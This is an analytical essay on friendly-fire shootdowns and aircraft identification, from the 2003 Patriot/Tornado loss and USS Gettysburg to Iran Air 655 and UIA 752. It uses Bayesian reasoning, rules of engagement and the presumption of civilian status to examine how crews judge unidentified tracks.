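The 2003 campaign totals were 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties. If these totals set the odds before any evidence, the odds that an object is a missile are about 1 to 4,556. If no missile replies and, purely for illustration, 5 percent of friends fail to reply, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Silence therefore raises the odds of a missile to 20 to 4,556, or about 1 to 228, which is a probability of about 0.4 percent.

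Counting flights gives the same answer. Five percent of 41,000 is 2,050 silent friendly flights. Adding the nine silent missiles makes 2,059 silent objects, so an object picked at random from these will be a missile about once in 229 tries.

The next table repeats the calculation for other failure rates. The last column gives the combined likelihood ratio needed from all further evidence to make the object as likely to be a missile as a friend.

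| Friends that fail to reply (assumed) | Silent friendly sorties | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a silent object is a missile | Further ratio needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,200 | 5 | 0.1% | 911 |
| 5% | 2,050 | 20 | 0.4% | 228 |
| 1% | 410 | 100 | 2% | 46 |
| 0.1% | 41 | 1,000 | 18% | 4.6 |

At a 5 percent failure rate, the crew needs other evidence that is 228 times as likely from a missile as from a silent friendly aircraft just to reach even odds. Ballistic missiles come down much faster than aircraft fly, so one speed measurement could supply a ratio in the thousands if the track is accurate. Cruise missiles and anti-radiation missiles fly more like aircraft, so their speed and course are much weaker evidence. At even odds, half the shots would still be at friendly aircraft. Whether the crew should fire at those odds depends on how much harm each kind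 of mistake would do.

A fair objection to the starting odds of 1 to 4,556 is that they are an average for the whole campaign, and conditions differ for each crew. Missiles tend to arrive in bursts, sometimes after a warning from another sensor, and most friendly sorties never fly towards a given battery. A crew that has just heard of a launch should therefore start with much higher odds that an object is an enemy, and a missing reply could reasonably persuade it that the object is hostile. But local knowledge can also lower the odds. A battery beside a friendly air base, when aircraft are due home, should expect even more friends than the average suggests, and the Tornado was on its way to such a base. A crew should start from its best estimate for that hour and direction, but without communications it has very little to base one on.

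### Counting the same silence twice

The lack of an IFF reply was one of Patriot's criteria for hostile missiles. When the Patriot crew saw a missile symbol on its screen, challenged the Tornado and got no reply, it seemed to have two separate reasons to fire, but the symbol was already based partly on the lack of a reply.

Treating two silences as independent can cause a large error. Multiplying 20 by 20 gives a ratio of 400 and puts the probability of a missile at about 8 percent, when the correct figure on the same assumptions is about 0.4 percent. The silences are not independent because a transponder with a dead power supply will answer neither challenge.

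Some silences have passing causes, such as an aircraft that banks and briefly hides its antenna. Suppose 5 percent of friendly aircraft fail to reply, 4 percent because of lasting faults and 1 percent because of passing ones. A second challenge clears nearly all of the 1 percent, so about 4 percent of friends stay silent both times. The second silence therefore raises the likelihood ratio only from 20 to about 25, which adds little evidence that the aircraft is not a friend. A second challenge is still worthwhile because a valid reply would almost certainly mean the aircraft is friendly.

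A challenge from a neighbouring battery is a somewhat better test because it rules out a fault in the first battery's interrogator, but it still depends on the same transponder. Fully independent evidence has to come from another source, such as a flight plan, a radio call or another radar that has tracked the aircraft since take-off.

### A category with almost no members

The Tornado was labeled an anti-radiation missile, and that label was probably less likely to be correct than a ballistic missile label. The Defense Science Board counts nine ballistic missiles in its summary and mentions no Iraqi anti-radiation missiles.

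Suppose a planner had expected Iraq to fire one such missile in the whole campaign. The starting odds that an object was a missile rather than a friendly aircraft would be 1 to 41,000. If 5 percent of friends are again silent, a missing reply raises those odds to 1 to 2,050. If the broad flight-path criteria fitted every real missile but also 1 in 100 of the silent friendly flights at some point in their descent, a match would raise the odds to about 1 to 20. About 95 percent of the objects that failed to reply and flew like a missile would still be friendly. For half of them to be missiles, the criteria could fit only 1 in 2,050 of the silent friends. Criteria that a routine landing approach could satisfy were unlikely to be that selective.

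If Iraq fired no such missiles, every object with that label was a false alarm, and a better radar would have produced fewer of these labels, but none would have been correct. Planners cannot know in advance that a category will be empty, but they can track how often the label appears. If batteries see the symbol several times a week and no missile ever lands, most of the symbols are false, and headquarters can tell the crews this before one of them has only a minute to decide whether to fire.

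### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

Crews in the Red Sea had much better reason to expect missiles. The cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group, which was fighting the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Hours after the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets, the Houthis fired back, sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to the Navy's account in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

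Two F/A-18F Super Hornets were then returning to the carrier, one of them a tanker that had just refuelled the other. The fullest accounts of what followed are TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and a report in Air Force Times, both based on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the ship's crew came to identify them as anti-ship cruise missiles.

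In about a minute, the Gettysburg fired a missile at each jet. The tanker's crew thought the ship was shooting at a drone, then saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second crew considered ejecting, but the pilot lit the afterburners and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The ship tracked a third jet without firing at it.

Meanwhile, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track labeled as a missile, and somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

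The ship's equipment had been failing for weeks. Sailors told the investigators about intermittent IFF faults: old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and the system did not match replies to the tracks that the ships shared. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities, had gone down for about three hours that evening and come back roughly two hours before the shots. According to TWZ, the cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. TWZ also reports that the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble.

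The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift on watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators had not heard that the IFF was faulty.

The watch had both inputs to Bayes's rule wrong. It believed that no friends were left in the air, which made an enemy look almost certain before anybody considered IFF. It also believed that IFF and Link 16 were working ("expectation and false belief", in the investigators' phrase), so the lack of a friendly identity seemed to be strong evidence of an enemy when it may have been almost no evidence. Anyone who holds both beliefs will conclude that an unknown object approaching the carrier is a missile. The crew needed to know how many aircraft were still out and that its own equipment was unreliable. Better reasoning from the same beliefs would not have saved the jets.

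The investigators still placed most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to the crew. They also criticised people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigators found sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. They said the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

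Training and planning matter partly because a crew learns from them which friends to expect. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had returned to the Red Sea three days earlier. It took no part in planning the attack on Yemen, though it was responsible for the group's air defence. The carrier air wing's air defence brief for that night did not reach every unit. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt drones, which changed who would be in the air and for how long. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors about it.

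The Navy's short summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. That seems too narrow, because the investigation lists the equipment's condition among the reasons for faulting the captain, on the grounds that he could have understood the defects and allowed for them. The Navy heavily redacted the published version, so outsiders cannot judge how much the investigators thought each failure contributed.

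### The three F-15s over Kuwait

Much less is known about the loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, during a war with Iran. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks, and that all six crew members had ejected safely. Many people took this to mean a Patriot battery, which New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) still called the general consensus on 5 March. By then The Wall Street Journal had reported, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had hit all three jets with three missiles (TWZ, 2026). Newdick's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026)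 described a video, probably genuine but unconfirmed, that points to a close-range shot from a fighter. In June, Naylor's *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (2026) gave the fighter account as fact, but the defence publisher Janes describes the single-F/A-18 claim as uncorroborated. The fighter now looks more likely than the Patriot, but no official finding explains whether anybody used IFF, whether it failed or what the pilot thought he was shooting at.

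The most recent case is also unresolved. An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and CENTCOM has preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It is not yet clear whether anything hit the jet before the pilot ejected.

### Better transponders and shared tracks

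One natural response is to fix the equipment. If friends always replied and every unit saw the same picture of the sky, crews would seldom have to judge what a missing reply meant and would have little practical need for Bayes's rule.

Few changes to doctrine or training could be expected to help as much as more reliable transponders. The number of friends at risk falls in direct proportion to the failure rate, so on the 2003 figures, cutting the rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce the number of silent friendly sorties from 2,050 to 41. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado.

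But treating silence as proof of an enemy would still be a bad rule. With 41 silent friends and nine missiles, about four in five silent objects are friendly. The rule would do harm less often, but it would probably still be wrong each time a crew applied it without other evidence.

Modernised ships can have IFF failures too. The Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation that included its air defence equipment, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. A Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF problem involved software and also affected the fleet's other surface warships. Another officer put the cost of correcting the Aegis deficiencies since the incident at more than $55 million.

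An average failure rate conceals this kind of fault. A rate of 5 percent might mean that 5 percent of aircraft have dead transponders, in which case most friends still answer and the crew can see that its system works. It might also mean that a ship's software loses every reply 5 percent of the time. Every friend in range then stops answering at once, and if nothing warns the crew, it has no reason to suspect its own equipment. Good equipment makes this worse in one respect, because people who have rarely seen a system fail are quicker to take a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft isn't a friend. A display of how many known friends had answered in the last minute would help with this fault, and so would a rule that each watch tells the next what is broken.

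Shared tracks can also help, since they let a crew recognise a friend whose transponder is dead. The Defense Science Board wanted this in 2005. It observed that the links and architecture needed for Patriot, Aegis and AWACS (the Air Force's radar aircraft) to routinely exchange data and match their tracks were "simply not there", though people tended to assume they were. A Patriot battery, it wrote, could be "very much alone". By 2024 the Gettysburg had such a network. It had dropped out repeatedly in the hours and days before the incident, but it worked well enough that the strike group's lawyer could see friendly markings on the supposed missile. This supports the case for sharing, since the correct identification was on somebody's screen. But it had not reached the people who were about to fire, and the same links can carry a wrong label from one ship to the rest.

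Military upgrades also do little for civilians, because airliners have neither Mode 5 nor Link 16.

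## How rules treat an aircraft nobody has identified

An airliner cannot answer an encrypted military challenge, and a warship's crew may have only a few minutes to identify it. Until they do, they need a default rule for an aircraft they have not classified as friend or enemy. In the American forces, that rule comes partly from an order about when to shoot and partly from the right of self-defence.

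### Weapons free, weapons tight, weapons hold

The order is called the weapons control status. According to *Countering Air and Missile Threats*, the joint doctrine also known as *JP 3-01*, an air defence commander declares a status for a particular area and time. There are three:

| Status | Track identified as hostile | Track nobody has identified | Track identified as friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
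| Weapons free | May fire | May fire | May not fire |
| Weapons tight | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |
| Weapons hold | Only on a direct order | Only on a direct order | May not fire |

Free and tight differ only in how they treat unidentified aircraft. Hold is stricter than both and requires a crew to wait for an order even when it is sure it has found an enemy. The 1991 ban on firing Patriots at aircraft was in effect a hold that applied only to aircraft.

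Weapons free status suits places where no friendly or civilian aircraft should be. JP 3-01 describes weapons free zones around important facilities, where crews may fire at any target "not positively recognized as friendly". Read literally, that includes airliners, because they are neutral rather than friendly, so other rules have to protect them.

Crews may fire in self-defence under any weapon control status. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper on existing doctrine, describes the right as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures. How far a hold order protects an unidentified aircraft therefore depends on how self-defence is defined. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 fired under this exception.

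### Hostile act and hostile intent

A crew may use force in self-defence against a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force, or against hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. It may therefore shoot before anyone has shot at it. A hostile act is usually visible, but the crew has to infer intent from signs such as course, speed and radio silence, and an innocent pilot may show all of these.

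Both sides infer intent from each other's movements. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, says that one purpose of the rules of engagement is to keep American actions from pushing a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response. If a cruiser speeds towards a gunboat to investigate, the gunboat's crew may think an attack is coming and turn to face it. The cruiser's captain may then take the turn as a sign of hostile intent.

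The Iraqi attack that killed 37 sailors on USS Stark in May 1987 made American captains much more worried about waiting too long. Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Navy's revised rules stressed that captains "do not have to be shot at before responding". In September 1987 the United States also gave pilots over the Persian Gulf part of the work of identification. It issued a new notice that told them to listen on the distress frequencies and warned that an aircraft might be at risk if it ignored a request to identify itself or flew in a threatening manner.

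The idea of striking first had some precedent. A standing order for captains of American ships in the Gulf included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", and parts of the order dated from September 1986, eight months before the attack on the Stark.

By the following summer the ships had two instructions that were hard to reconcile. The rules of engagement, which were close to weapons tight, required positive identification before a crew declared an aircraft hostile and fired on it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But a task group message of May 1988 on air defence told crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which included every airliner that took off from an Iranian airport. This was a default-hostile rule, one that treats an unidentified aircraft as an enemy until somebody shows otherwise.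 It governed only the label and did not give crews permission to fire.

### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments by Crowe and by General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM.

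At about 7 a.m. Iranian time, the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw seven Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. Soon there were thirteen. A commander sent the Vincennes north to investigate, and at 9:45 the crew of its helicopter reported that one group of boats had fired at them. The Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, headed for the boats at high speed with the Montgomery. He asked for permission to fire, received it at 10:11 and opened fire at 10:13.

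The official account presents this as a response to approaching gunboats. A critical article that the U.S. Naval Institute published five years later disputes that. The helicopter pilot had admitted under oath that he flew within two or three miles of the boats, though he had orders to stay at least four miles away. Crowe later told Congress that the ship's recordings showed the boats turning towards the Vincennes a minute after Rogers had received permission to fire. According to the article, the cruiser was inside Iranian waters by then. Rogers denied ever entering them, but Fogarty wrote in his full findings that the ship did so during the engagement. The fight gave the crew one of its best reasons to suspect an aircraft coming from Iran.

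Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17. The airfield served both civilian and military aircraft. The cruiser's radar picked up the Airbus when it was 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as the May message required.

The sailor responsible for identification checked the airline schedule at his console. It listed Flight 655 for 9:50, but the aircraft left 27 minutes late, at 10:17. He did not connect the aircraft with Flight 655, probably because no departure was scheduled for 10:17. But the next civilian departure listed that day was at 12:40, so a late Flight 655 was the obvious civilian candidate.

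He also sent an IFF challenge from a separate control box, which accepted replies only from a distance the operator had to set by hand. He selected the airliner's track while the plane was still near the runway and left the setting there for almost 90 seconds as it flew away. A reply then arrived in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The operator announced a possible F-14. The ship's main computer never recorded a Mode 2 reply from the airliner, only code 6760 in Mode 3, which civilian aircraft use.

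Other crew members accepted the F-14 report, and several thought the ship's intelligence team had made it independently, which the team denied. An officer behind Captain Rogers did say "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The track's number also changed. The Vincennes had called it 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, called it 4131. When their computers matched the two tracks over a data link, the Vincennes adopted 4131. Within a few minutes, a British destroyer transmitted the number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east, so anybody who then asked for 4474 would get data on the wrong aircraft.

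The crew of the Vincennes could have mixed up the two tracks even if, as Fogarty concluded, the data link did not. Shortly before Rogers decided to fire, an operator on the ship called up track 4474, an aircraft flying at 448 knots, for five seconds. Two of the crew remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, but the Airbus flew at about 385 knots at most before the missiles hit it. The match with 4474 suggests but does not prove that someone read out the wrong figures. Rogers later wrote that the reappearance of 4474 had contributed to his decision. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, however, he had settled on firing before then.

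The most puzzling error concerned altitude. The recordings show the Airbus climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, but as it came within about 15 miles, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began to report that it was descending. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he relied on what people told him. The officer advising him on air threats had the correct figure on a small readout at his own console but did not check it. Fogarty suggested that the sailor might have read out the falling distance as the altitude, or might have unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected because he was under stress.

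At 10:21 the crew of the Vincennes told headquarters that they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed but told them to warn it first. The two American ships sent nine radio warnings in all, and the pilot answered none. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, partly because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals of the kind an attacking fighter might use. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05, when the aircraft was about 11 miles away. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, about eight miles from the Vincennes. The airliner was still climbing inside its assigned airway.

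### Admiral Crowe's defence of the captain

When Crowe reviewed the investigation, he did not think the outcome would have been different if the operator had changed one setting on his IFF box, even though nobody might then have mentioned an F-14. Without the Mode 2 report, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have done the same thing. In his view, as long as the track might be hostile, the captain had the same duty as if it had been a known F-14.

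Crowe meant this as a defence of Rogers, since errors that made no difference were no reason to punish anyone. But it is a serious criticism of the rule. On his account, failing to identify the airliner was enough for the crew to shoot it down, even if they had not misidentified it. He also wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect a link between the aircraft and the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that the proof never came.

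Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe thought the altitude report was unlikely to have been decisive. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer, which showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code.

The best evidence against Crowe comes from the Sides. Her captain, David Carlson, had heard that the track was an F-14 but judged it no threat because it was climbing, fairly slow and emitting no radar signals, and because he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. An officer who believed the wrong label could therefore still judge the threat correctly. Carlson's position was easier, because the aircraft was flying past his ship and towards the Vincennes. He gave this account four years later, as a critic of Rogers, but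 Fogarty's 1988 report records much the same reasoning. Carlson also accepted some blame. Sailors on the Sides had recognised a civilian transponder code, but that information did not reach him in time, and he did not challenge Rogers over the radio.

Crowe probably went too far in treating the outcome as nearly inevitable. His account of what the rule demanded is harder to dismiss, because he was the country's most senior military officer and approved of the rule's effect. Fogarty had recommended no change to the rules of engagement, while Crist ordered staff to correct the instruction to label all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. These positions are compatible because the faulty instruction was in the message, not the rules, but a review of the rules alone would have missed it.

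### Three reasons to assume the worst

The argument for treating unidentified aircraft as hostile by default is that a crew has too little time to identify every aircraft, waiting can get the crew killed if one attacks, and an innocent pilot can easily show that he is innocent. If all three claims are true, it seems fair to expect the pilot to prove he is not a threat. The Vincennes case can be used to test each claim.

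Rogers had little time to decide. Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missiles' impact. He knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, while he was also fighting the gunboats. One of his two main guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. He also could not wait indefinitely. According to the investigation, Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, and the ship's own missiles became less likely to hit inside 10. At its speed, the airliner needed about a minute and a half to close from 20 miles to 10.

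The Navy created some of this pressure itself, however. The U.S. Naval Institute article points out that Rogers had raced towards the boats for half an hour, and that a slower approach would have given him more time to assess the situation. The crew also had enough time for some useful checks. Glancing at the altitude readout takes a second or two, and the correct transponder code was already in the computer. A rule requiring someone to read those two figures aloud before firing would hardly have delayed the shot.

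Missing a real attack was also dangerous, as the Stark had shown. According to the investigation, there had been recent warnings of an Iranian attack over the American holiday weekend, and in April Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with the US Navy. But the investigation also includes reasons to think an attack by this aircraft unlikely. Iran had rarely used fighters against ships since August 1986, and its last confirmed air attack on shipping, in February 1988, involved F-4s. There was no record of an F-14 bombing a ship, though the aircraft could be adapted to do so.

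The weakest claim is that innocent pilots can identify themselves. Flight 655 transmitted its civilian code from take-off until the missiles hit. It also stayed in its airway, climbed as an airliner should and reported its position to air traffic control. The US Department of Defense inquiry nevertheless treated all of this as weak evidence, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode 3 and followed civilian routes. The standing order also warned that a suicide attacker would probably behave in a "normal" way until the last moment, so flying normally could not show that an aircraft was harmless.

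The warnings also gave the pilot of Flight 655 little chance to show he was a civilian. Five of the nine were on the military distress frequency, where the Navy had told arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer. The other four were on the civilian distress frequency, but the pilot was climbing out of a busy airport and probably talking to two groups of controllers on other channels. Most of the warnings addressed an "unknown aircraft" or "Iranian F-14" by course and speed, so a pilot who heard one might reasonably have thought it was for somebody else. The Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that only one, from the Sides, was unmistakably for Flight 655. It came about 40 seconds before the launch.

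The Vincennes could not quickly call the pilot on the air traffic controllers' channel, because American ships in the Gulf had one suitable radio each and might need an hour to change its preset frequencies. Pointing a fire-control radar at the aircraft was no better as a warning, because airliners do not normally carry a receiver that would detect it. Carlson said that Iranian military pilots turned back when an American ship did this, so an aircraft that kept coming was, if anything, slightly more likely to be an airliner.

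Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June the frigate USS Halyburton had challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot answered and turned as the ship instructed, and nearly hit another airliner. Crews had little practice challenging airliners. Of the 150 challenges American ships in the Gulf issued in the month before the disaster, only two went to commercial aircraft.

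Fogarty wrote that a crew could treat any approaching aircraft as a threat unless someone had seen that it was harmless, though the crew would probably not do so if the aircraft was above 25,000 feet. No American fighter was near enough to look at Flight 655, and an airliner seven minutes out of Bandar Abbas could not have climbed that high, so the pilot had no practical way to satisfy the rule. A rule that presumes unidentified aircraft are hostile is fair only if it names at least one proof of innocence that an ordinary pilot can give in the time available, and if crews are ready to accept that proof.

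### How sure should a captain be?

A simple calculation shows how the costs of the two mistakes affect the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is about to attack, W the cost of shooting down an innocent aircraft, and M the cost of a missed attack. The expected cost of firing is (1 − *p*) × W, because firing is a mistake only if the aircraft is innocent. The expected cost of holding fire is *p* × M. Firing costs less when

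*p* > W ÷ (W + M)

In terms of odds, the captain should fire when the odds of an attack exceed W to M.

The mistaken shot in 1988 killed 290 people, and the missed attack on the Stark killed 37. If only lives count, those figures give a threshold of 290 ÷ 327, or 0.89, so the captain should be almost 90 percent sure that the aircraft is hostile before he fires. If a missed attack would instead kill a whole crew of 348, the threshold is 290 ÷ 638, or 0.45, and he should fire even if the aircraft is slightly more likely to be harmless than hostile.

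Whether the evidence on the Vincennes reached either threshold depends partly on how likely an attack was to begin with. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday, and Iranian F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there for eight days. None of those patrols had attacked a ship, but counting each one as an attack, a very generous assumption, gives starting odds of 1 to 10 that a departing aircraft was an attacker. By Bayes's rule, reaching the 0.89 threshold would then take further evidence about 78 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an airliner. Reaching 0.45 would take evidence about 8 times as likely.

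If true, the two false reports, of a military code and a descent, could together have multiplied the odds that the aircraft was hostile by 78. The remaining evidence of a threat was that it was flying towards the ships during a battle and not answering. Its civilian code, steady climb and position in an airway pointed the other way. The battle alone might have multiplied the odds by 8, given what Iranian fighters had done in April. So on the true facts, a captain might have justified firing if he expected an attack to kill everyone aboard his ship, but not if he expected losses like the Stark's. The second expectation seems more realistic, since the Stark stayed afloat after two Exocet hits.

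The formula leaves out a good deal. Rogers did not know that 290 people were aboard, so W should be an average over everything an innocent track might be. Calling the airliner an F-14 was doubly dangerous because it made an attack seem more likely and also removed the passengers from the calculation. If a captain is certain that he is looking at an F-14, which carries two people, the only innocent possibility left is a fighter on patrol. With W at 2 and M at 37, the threshold drops to 0.05.

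M is also uncertain. An attacker may miss, or the ship's other defences may stop the weapon. If holding fire against a real attacker has only an even chance of leading to the Stark's losses, M falls to 18.5 and the threshold rises to 0.94. But M could also be higher, because losing a cruiser does harm beyond the deaths, as does showing an enemy that American ships will not defend themselves. Shooting down an airliner can also provoke retaliation. There is no obvious way to weigh these harms against deaths.

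The formula also assumes that the captain must fire or give up the chance. Often he can wait ten seconds, which is worthwhile if a quick check might change his mind. To his credit, Rogers waited as the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 11, but the crew used the time to repeat warnings and pass on incorrect altitude reports.

Counting every life equally is itself a moral choice. A captain has a special duty to his crew, but sailors, unlike airline passengers, have accepted some risk of attack as part of their work. People can reasonably disagree about how far each consideration should move the threshold.

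A rule also applies to many aircraft. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week that July. A threshold that seems defensible for one captain on one morning may, over a year of ambiguous tracks, lead captains to shoot down several airliners for every attack it prevents. Because each captain sees only his own case, the people who write default rules ought to consider that total.

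### The presumption of civilian status

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about the person's status. In case of doubt, the attacker must also presume that the enemy is not using objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, for military action.

The treaty fits an unidentified radar track imperfectly. The presumption about objects helps when a crew knows it is looking at an airliner but is unsure whether it is being misused. Its requirements are less clear when the crew cannot tell an airliner from a fighter, because a fighter is not normally a civilian object. The presumption about persons seems more useful in that case, since the doubt extends to whoever is on board. When Britain ratified the treaty, it stated that it understood the presumption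 about persons to apply only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment, and not to override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, and for some years its Defense Department rejected the presumption. The 2016 version of the department's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The department reversed this position in July 2023. The revised manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. It does not require certainty or specify a probability.

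That wording would not have permitted the crew of the Vincennes to treat an aircraft as an enemy merely because it came from Iran. It might still have permitted them to fire, because Rogers had reports indicating a military aircraft and the revision still allows self-defence. The outcome depends largely on what counts as hostile intent. If approaching a ship without answering the radio is enough, an airliner running late can lose the presumption even though its pilot has done nothing unusual. The presumption gives airliners some protection if the crew also needs a sign that an airliner would seldom give, such as a confirmed dive towards the ship.

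The strongest objection to such a presumption is that enemies will exploit it. An attacker who knows that crews must spare apparent civilians can fly a civilian route and transmit a civilian code, and Iraqi aircraft did use civilian routes to attack ships in the Gulf. Crews therefore have good reason to watch an apparent airliner closely and warn it early, but less reason to shoot at it, because genuine airliners vastly outnumber disguised attackers and will usually be the victims of a mistake.

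### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

A stricter rule helps only if crews follow it. Early on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Like Flight 655, it had taken off late, in this case by almost an hour. Air traffic control had cleared it to leave, and its transponder was working.

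Iran's final investigation report, published in 2021, blamed the operator of a mobile missile unit. The crew had moved the unit and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not get through, and he fired without approval.

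According to the report, the operator's procedures forbade him to fire without an order if his unit lost contact with its command centre, a rule much like weapons hold. Iran therefore had, at least on paper, a safer default than the one on the Vincennes. It failed when the frightened operator, expecting an American cruise missile, had only seconds to decide. This account warrants some caution because Iran investigated its own forces and placed most of the blame on one junior crew. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that led to it.

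Those officials had expected retaliation but kept the airspace open. If they had grounded civilian flights for the night, the operator could have made the same mistake about an unidentified track without endangering passengers.

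## How target categories widen over time

Phalanx entered service in 1980 and Patriot in 1984. Both have since fired at kinds of target that their first versions could not handle, and armed forces have used both in settings the original designers did not have in mind. In some cases a government decided on the change and tested it, while in others the category widened without anyone rewriting anything.

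Category drift is a change in what a target category covers in practice. Someone may extend the written category, as when a navy approves an anti-missile gun for use against boats. The wording may also stay the same while the surroundings change, so that different objects fit it. In mid-ocean, "fast and approaching" describes little except missiles, but near an airport it also describes airliners. Or people may allow a use as an exception and repeat it until it becomes habit.

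Habit can widen a category even if the target profile never changes, because the crew's judgement also affects what the system fires at. Suppose a computer labels 100 tracks as missiles and 10 of the labels are wrong. A crew that checks each track and catches 8 of the mistakes fires at 92 objects, 2 of them by mistake. If the crew gets into the habit of letting the computer fire by itself, the system fires at all 100, 10 of them by mistake.

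### Patriot from 1984 to 2003

Engineers took the logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for fighting at the edge of space. Hawley writes that Patriot included the mode partly because it was available. The Army's first guidance told units not to use it, but Hawley thinks the Army did not fully grasp how much Patriot's lower and more crowded airspace mattered.

From 1988 the Army deliberately extended the category through upgrades known as PAC-1 and PAC-2, which gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. It had good reason to do so, as Iraq's Scud attacks soon showed. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for semi-automatic mode, so a battery could engage them only in automatic mode, contrary to the original guidance.

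Automatic mode then became a habit. Crews used it against Scuds in 1991, and the Army came to trust it. Hawley mentions reports, which he calls anecdotal, of close calls in that war in which the system misclassified or misidentified friendly aircraft. Patriot hit no friendly aircraft, which must have made the mode seem safer than the evidence justified. Success against ballistic missiles showed little about how well it could tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

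In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this and raised it with the people who developed the system and its training, but he says his warnings had no effect. After the war the Army put less experienced crews on Patriot and gave them less training. Some of the same kinds of mistake appeared in operational tests, and Hawley says the Army did not act on those either.

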